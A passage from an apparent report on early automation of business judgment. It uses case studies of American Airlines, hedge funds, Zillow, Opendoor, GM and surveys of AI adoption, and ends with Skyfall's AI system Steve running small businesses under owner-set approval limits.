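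Bessent's version would limit delegation less than it seems. An officer who approves every strike that an AI system proposes is "involved", but the AI is still making the decision. The rule as he described it covers launching major operations, but many uncheckable decisions come long before that, such as which weapons to buy or which campaign to prepare for. Even a stricter rule would be hard to enforce, because an outsider who sees a general's signature on an order can't tell who chose the target.

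Inspections could help, but they might also reveal how far ahead or behind each country is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. An agreement would work best if inspectors could confirm that people were making the decisions but could not find out how good the AI was. Neither country has proposed anything so specific. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, but in the same interview he said that American developers needed to keep their lead over China.

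## What happened to firms that automated judgment early

Firms let software set prices, trade shares and value houses long before today's AI models existed. The best-known cases are a biased sample, because writers retell stories of large gains, like American Airlines', and large losses, like Zillow's, while a small firm that automated its pricing and went bankrupt usually goes unreported and leaves little data. These firms also had an easier problem than the pump maker choosing between Brazil and Indonesia. Almost all of them could eventually find out whether their software had decided well, since an airline can see how full its planes are and a house eventually sells for some price.

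The cases differ in how soon the firm found out, and in how much money it had committed by then.

| Firm | What it automated | When results came | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Airlines | How many seats to sell at each fare | When each flight left | Large gains, until other airlines copied the method |
| Systematic hedge funds | Choice of trades | Within days, but mixed with a lot of luck | About level with human traders on average |
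| Zillow | Offers for houses | After months | Closed the business after heavy losses |
| Opendoor | Offers for houses | After months | Still in business and still losing money |
| General Motors | Factory work | Within days or weeks | Lost market share |

### American Airlines and People Express

Airlines use *yield management* to decide how many seats to hold back for customers who book later and pay more. An airline can sell a seat cheaply to a holidaymaker a month ahead, or hold it for a business traveller who will pay full price the day before. If nobody buys the seat before the plane leaves, it earns nothing. American Airlines began researching the problem in the early 1960s and came to rely on mathematical models for these decisions. Its managers still chose which fares to offer and which rivals to compete with, and they could overrule the models.

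Under the simplest version of the rule, an airline sells a seat at the discount fare *d* unless the chance of later selling it at the full fare *f* is greater than *d* ÷ *f*. With a full fare of $403 and a discount fare of $109, that threshold is about 27 per cent. Suppose a plane has 150 seats and attracts an average of 40 full-fare customers, give or take about ten. The chance of more than 46 full-fare customers is roughly 27 per cent, so the airline should hold back 46 seats for them and sell the other 104 at $109. If it fills those 104, it can expect to take about $26,800, compared with $14,850 for a rival that fills an identical plane at $99 a seat.

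This example uses real fares but invented demand. People Express began flying from Newark in April 1981 with very low fares and few frills, according to AirlineGeeks' *Grounded* (2025). It carried 1 million passengers that year and nearly 12 million in 1985, according to Time's *Air Pocket in the Revolution*. On 17 January 1985 American responded with its "Ultimate Super Saver" fares. The Flying Moose's *How American Airlines weaponised data* gives the new price from Chicago to Los Angeles as $109, down from $403. These fares came with conditions, such as booking 14 days ahead or staying over a Saturday night, that most business travellers would not accept. American could therefore come close to People Express's prices on seats it would otherwise have flown empty, and still charge full fare for the rest.

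American could tell quickly whether this was working, because every departure produced a result. By the earlier arithmetic, a firm needs about 385 decisions from each of two methods to detect a ten-point gap between them, and a large airline has that many flights in a day. Unlike the pump maker, American could also estimate how much better it could have done. After a flight had left, analysts could work out the most its customers would have paid under the best possible mix of bookings, although they had to guess at the demand from people who gave up without booking.

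American also increased its exposure in steps. It introduced Super Saver fares in 1977 on routes between New York and California, then extended them to its domestic network in 1978, as View from the Wing's *Doug Parker Gives An Airline Pricing Masterclass* describes. It had offered such fares for about eight years before it used them in 1985 to undercut low-cost carriers across the country.

*Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) estimates the benefit at $1.4 billion over three years and projects more than $500 million a year after that. Thomas Cook, who led American's research group, wrote in 1989 that a good system could raise revenue by 5 to 7 per cent. These estimates come from people who built such systems, and the $1.4 billion covers years after American's competition with People Express had ended.

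People Express made a profit of $10 million in 1983 but lost $53 million in the first quarter of 1986 and at least as much in the second (Los Angeles Times, 1986). That summer its founder, Donald Burr, put part or possibly all of the airline up for sale, although it was the country's fifth largest and had taken in nearly $1 billion in revenue the year before (Time). The holding company Texas Air bought it. Burr had seen the danger and called yield management a "shot across our bow" (quoted in Donovan).

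People Express's losses probably had causes besides American's software. The airline bought planes and added flights so fast that it filled only 60 per cent of its seats in early 1986, down from 75 per cent in 1983, when it needed 65 per cent to break even. It also bought the struggling Frontier Airlines in October 1985. But The Flying Moose dates the airline's slide into heavy losses to mid-1985, after American cut its fares and before People Express bought Frontier, which fits the view that the fare cuts did serious damage.

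American's lead over other large airlines was shorter. View from the Wing writes that they copied the method quickly, and American helped to spread it. *American Airlines*, a history by the operations research society INFORMS, says Cook's group grew from 13 people in 1982 to about 700 in 1992 and began selling its skills to outsiders. Early clients included the Australian airline Qantas and the French and American railways. By 1999 most of the world's major airlines had some form of yield management.

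American needed only a few years' lead, because People Express ran out of money before it could build anything comparable. This is the airline case's best support for the idea that an early adopter can win for good. But American relied on models it could check every day, and people made the strategic decision to cut fares.

### Funds that trade by rule

In a systematic hedge fund, a computer program chooses the trades with little or no daily human intervention, while in a discretionary fund people choose them. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, compared the two kinds of fund from 1996 to 2014 and found that they performed about equally well after adjusting for risk. The researchers worked for or advised Man Group, which runs systematic funds, so they had little reason to understate those funds' performance.

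If automating trades early gave a lasting edge, the average systematic fund should have pulled ahead over 19 years. Some funds may have done so while weaker imitators dragged down the average. Investors would have found it hard to tell the skilled funds from the imitators, even with daily prices. Suppose a skilled fund earns a yearly return, beyond what the market explains, equal to half the usual yearly swing in its results. Luck averages out only with the square root of time, so the fund's record typically stands out from chance after *T* years, where 0.5 × √*T* = 1.96, or about 15 years. A fund makes far more decisions than the pump maker, yet its investors may still need more than a decade to know whether it is skilled.

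Rivals also erode the gains. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 patterns that researchers had found in share prices, such as a tendency for recent winners to keep rising. After the research came out, trading on these patterns earned 58 per cent less than it had in the original studies. They estimated that at most 26 of those 58 points arose because some patterns had been partly flukes, and attributed the rest to investors who read the research and traded on it.

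The strongest counterexample is Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), it earned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Renaissance began early, kept its methods secret and closed the fund to outsiders, and its edge lasted for three decades. It also made enormous numbers of short-term trades, so it could test each idea far sooner than a fund that holds shares for years. Medallion is famous because it is so exceptional, and other firms can infer little from it about their own chances of building a similar fund.

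Newer funds use machine learning to choose shares. Rui Chen and Jinjuan Ren found in *Do AI-powered mutual funds perform better?* (2022) that these funds beat comparable funds run by people but did not beat the market. Part of their advantage came from lower trading costs, which any fund could achieve by trading less. The funds in the study predate the current generation of AI models, so funds using today's models might do better. But their competitors can use the same models, and one fund can beat the market only at the expense of other investors.

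### Zillow's house buying

Zillow runs property websites and publishes the "Zestimate", an estimate of each house's value. In 2018 it began buying houses to renovate and resell. An algorithm and a team of pricing analysts set the offers. Zillow told investors that its experience with pricing algorithms gave it a competitive advantage, and it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month. These details come from a court's summary of a shareholder lawsuit, in papers that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court.

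By early 2021 Zillow had fallen behind its competitors. Shareholders suing the company allege that it launched "Project Ketchup" to catch up, and that purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7 per cent. The number of homes Zillow bought more than doubled in a single quarter, which the company attributed to better pricing models and strong demand. The shareholders say Zillow also cut what it paid contractors, many of whom turned the work down, and unrenovated houses piled up. The courts have allowed the shareholders to sue as a group but haven't ruled on whether the allegations are true.

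In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. Its home business took in more than six times as much revenue as a year earlier, but the results that Zillow Group (2021) announced on 2 November showed that the business lost $422 million that quarter. The loss included a $304 million write-down on homes that Zillow had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow closed the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

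According to allegations in court papers, Zillow's managers overrode its algorithm by adding up to 7 per cent to offers on homes, so the company's losses may not prove, as many people claim, that companies shouldn't trust algorithms with large decisions. Zillow expected to lose up to $569 million on nearly 18,000 homes, or about $32,000 each. It planned to sell 7,000 of its homes for about $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. An extra 7 per cent on an offer of that size is $28,000, so adding that percentage to every offer would account for most of the expected loss. Managers probably added less than that to most offers, and bad forecasts and slow renovations must have caused some of the loss. Still, if the allegations are right, managers made the algorithm's errors more expensive by overriding it.

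Being able to override a system protects a firm only if the people overriding it have a good reason to. Zillow's managers were under pressure to buy more houses, and raising an offer does that immediately. The firm bears the cost months later, when it sells the house.

This delay explains much of the damage. A house sale gives a clear result, but in that quarter Zillow bought more than three homes for every one it sold, so it was making decisions much faster than it was learning how they had turned out. If it had bought only as many homes as it sold, it would have had about 6,600 fewer at risk when it discovered the problem.

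Zillow may also have had misleading evidence that its algorithm was accurate. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) argues that buyers and sellers rely on Zillow's published estimates, so a wrong estimate moves the sale price closer to it. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and Zillow's estimate is $420,000. If buyers go halfway towards the estimate, the house sells for $410,000, and an error of $20,000 looks like one of $10,000. The algorithm therefore appears more accurate as people trust it more. The study found evidence in Zillow's data that updates to the estimates influenced sales, and that the algorithm's measured confidence dropped suddenly in June 2021, when Zillow announced a major update.

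This resembles the self-confirming equilibrium in Neshenko and Ryall's model, except that here the forecast helps cause the result that confirms it. A company that tests its AI's forecasts against the prices other people pay needs to know whether those people have seen the forecasts.

Zillow survived because house buying was only part of its business. It ended the quarter with $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and its websites and related services made a pre-tax profit of $130 million. A company that only bought houses would have been much less able to absorb the losses from the same mistake.

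### Opendoor, the rival that carried on

Opendoor has been in the same business since 2014 and kept going after Zillow left, but outlasting a large competitor does not seem to have given it a lasting edge. In the second quarter of 2026 it lost $162 million and bought 4,378 homes, less than half as many as Zillow bought in its last full quarter, according to Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026). It has lost about $5.4 billion since it began. In November all its shares were worth about $1.4 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies Surges 13% in After-Hours Trading to $1.46* (2026).

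Opendoor's software may be valuing houses reasonably well despite these losses, since the company still spends too much for the number of houses it sells. It lost $1.3 billion in 2025, but Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026) attributes $924 million of that to retiring debt. In the second quarter of 2026, Opendoor earned about $22,000 on each home it sold, before overheads and interest. Share-based pay accounted for $239 million of its $335 million loss in the first half of that year. An outsider therefore can't judge the automated decisions by the company's profits alone.

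Opendoor has also been selling homes faster, so it can discover pricing mistakes before it has bought as many others at similar prices. In September 2025, 51 per cent of its homes on the market had been there for more than 120 days. By June 2026, only 9 per cent had. Opendoor also promotes "Cash Now, More Later", an arrangement in which it risks much less of its own money on each home.

Opendoor's new chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, has nevertheless pushed it to buy more aggressively. Meenan (2025), in *Opendoor Floats Plan to ‘Rebuild’ During Q3 Earnings Call*, reported that Nejatian wanted to move away from an "asset manager" mindset, in a year when Opendoor had almost lost its stock exchange listing. The company expects to be profitable over the twelve months following the end of 2026, on a measure that leaves out some costs. On that measure it lost only $30 million in the second quarter.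 Investors seem unsure, and the shares fell 13 per cent the day after it filed its third-quarter results (24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies (OPEN) Drops 13% After Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026)).

### General Motors and Toyota

General Motors made a strategic bet by automating so much so early, though it automated production rather than judgment. Under Roger Smith, who became chairman in 1981, the company spent tens of billions of dollars on robots, new factories and other technology, much of it meant to help GM overtake Japanese carmakers. Reporters described robots at its new Detroit-Hamtramck plant painting each other instead of the cars.

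Meanwhile, GM was running a much cheaper experiment in California. In 1984 it reopened a closed factory in Fremont as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota. Toyota managed the plant by its own methods, with many of the workers GM had employed there and without especially advanced machinery. In *The Machine That Changed the World*, Womack, Jones and Roos (1990) compared NUMMI with an ordinary GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and a Toyota plant in Japan.

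| Plant, 1987 | Hours to assemble a car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| GM, Framingham | 31 | 135 |
| NUMMI, Fremont | 19 | 45 |
| Toyota, Takaoka | 16 | 45 |

The comparison shows that GM could have got most of the improvement it wanted by reorganising the work, though it doesn't measure what GM's robots achieved, because Framingham was an old plant. Toyota also used robots, but it introduced them more gradually and usually improved a process before automating it.

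Factory managers get quick feedback because they can count cars and defects every day. But GM got into trouble because it had ordered equipment for several plants before the first ones worked well, much as Zillow bought houses before it had sold the earlier ones. GM's share of the US car market fell from about 45 per cent at the start of the decade to about 35 per cent at the end. Dull designs, poor quality and better imported cars had a lot to do with the fall, so nobody can say how much of it the automation caused. But the spending clearly did not give GM a lead over Toyota.

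A pump maker that delegates its strategy to AI would not need to buy robots, and it could stop far more cheaply. But it would have no equivalent of NUMMI, which let GM compare two factories making similar cars. The pump maker can't run a second copy of itself in which people chose the markets.

### Studies of many firms

Surveys of thousands of firms avoid the bias of picking famous cases. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses US Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI in production became less productive and less profitable at first, but the earlier adopters that survived later grew more strongly. Economists call this pattern a *J-curve*, because a graph of performance dips before it rises. Older firms suffered most, and about a third of their losses came from abandoning established ways of managing production,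 such as tracking performance and setting targets.

This is some of the best evidence that firms can gain from adopting early. An early adopter reorganises sooner and reaches the better years sooner, while a follower still has the dip ahead of it. If the dip comes mostly from reorganising, a rival can't avoid it by buying the same software later.

But McElheran and colleagues found the stronger growth among early adopters that had survived. As with the pump makers that risked ruin, the survivors' growth doesn't show whether adopting early was a good bet, because it leaves out any adopters that failed.

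The J-curve also makes it harder to learn from results. A firm whose profits fall in the year after adoption can't easily tell a temporary dip from a permanent mistake. It may keep a bad system too long because it expects a dip, or drop a good one just before the benefits arrive because it doesn't. The factories in the study could at least measure their output during the dip. A board that had handed over uncheckable decisions would have no comparable measure, so it could keep attributing bad years to a temporary dip indefinitely.

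Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, measured American firms' investment in AI by how many of their employees had AI skills. Firms that invested more grew faster, mainly by creating new products, and the growth was concentrated among firms that were already large. This fits the idea that a lead can grow over time, but it suggests that size matters as much as an early start. Firms with good prospects may also have hired more AI staff because they expected to grow, although Babina and colleagues tried to allow for this.

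More recent AI had done less for most firms by the start of 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on their productivity over the previous three years. Few of them can have gained a lasting edge from AI by then, though they may have been in the flat part of the J-curve, and models have improved a great deal since.

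These studies mostly measure whether a firm uses AI, not which decisions it leaves to AI. A manufacturer that uses AI to spot cracked castings counts as an adopter even if its board would never let software choose which market to enter. The studies are therefore better evidence about the costs of adopting any new technology than about delegating strategy.

### Companies with an AI in charge

A few companies have announced AI chief executives. The Chinese games company NetDragon named a virtual executive, Tang Yu, as the rotating head of a subsidiary in 2022, and the drinks company Dictador made a similar appointment. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), both systems supported decisions while people made the major ones, which is closer to advice than to delegation under this report's definition.

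In July 2026 Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, said it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and give an AI control of its pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. According to PYMNTS, people would keep only legal and regulatory duties such as filing taxes. Skyfall aimed to double the business's revenue within six months.

On 9 November Skyfall launched the system, Steve, and disclosed that Steve was already running three businesses. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, one had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7 per cent, another was still 3 per cent below its level when Skyfall bought it, and the third was too new to judge.

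The first business exceeded the goal early. But Skyfall AI's announcement gives growth over the last quarter, and Steve had been running the business for only "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. A handful of new customers can also double the revenue of a very small business, and revenue can rise without profit rising if the business spends more on advertising.

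Skyfall describes the second business more favourably than Stanciuc does. In its announcement, it leaves out the 3 per cent shortfall and says revenue has stabilised after five years of decline. That may be true, since the business is finding new customers again. But a business that shrinks by 17 per cent a year loses about 3 per cent in two months, so the shortfall could also mean that the decline has continued. A few more months of figures should show which it is.

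Steve has less authority than the July plan suggested. A human owner sets the direction and makes what Skyfall calls business-critical decisions. Before Steve acts, a separate program checks the action against the owner's rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner could let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and decide on larger ones personally. The owner has delegated many small decisions with quick results and kept the kind of decision the pump maker faces.

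That division makes sense given how Steve learns. It can attach a forecast, a time frame and a confidence level to each proposal, then compare the forecast with the result and adjust its model of the business. This works for marketing emails, where Steve tried several versions and kept the best performers. It would work much less well for choosing which product to build over the next three years. Steve can also change its own code and instructions. When two of its agents kept handing the same task back to each other during a website update, Steve changed its rules so that a coordinating agent would settle such disputes. A gradual drift towards a worse strategy might be harder to notice than that deadlock.

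Skyfall had some reason for caution. In late 2025 it published a game about managing an amusement park, and people did several times better at it than the leading AI models. Models have improved since, and Skyfall built Steve partly to overcome such weaknesses, but two months of trading can't show that Steve has overcome them.

Taking control back could be difficult. Skyfall was looking for businesses with an owner or only a few staff, and the Canadian news site BetaKit reported that any workers would receive a "generous departure package". Once those workers leave, there may be nobody left who knows how to run the business without Steve. Zillow's purchasing managers could change an offer because they still understood the work, even if some of their changes made matters worse.

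The small size of these businesses also limits what Skyfall can learn. A commentary in UNLEASH (2026) objected to the original plan because much of a chief executive's work is getting hundreds of people to understand a decision and carry it out, and a tiny software company has almost no one to persuade. This objection matters a great deal to a pump maker with factories, warehouses and distributors in several countries, though it matters less if future firms have few employees.

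Skyfall now plans to spend $2 million on five more young companies and run them entirely on Steve. It has also promised public dashboards showing each business's goals, decisions and results under an anonymous name. Eight businesses would still be too few to separate skill from luck on major decisions. But they could show whether an AI can keep small companies growing for longer than a quarter, provided Skyfall keeps reporting on all eight, including any it sells or closes.
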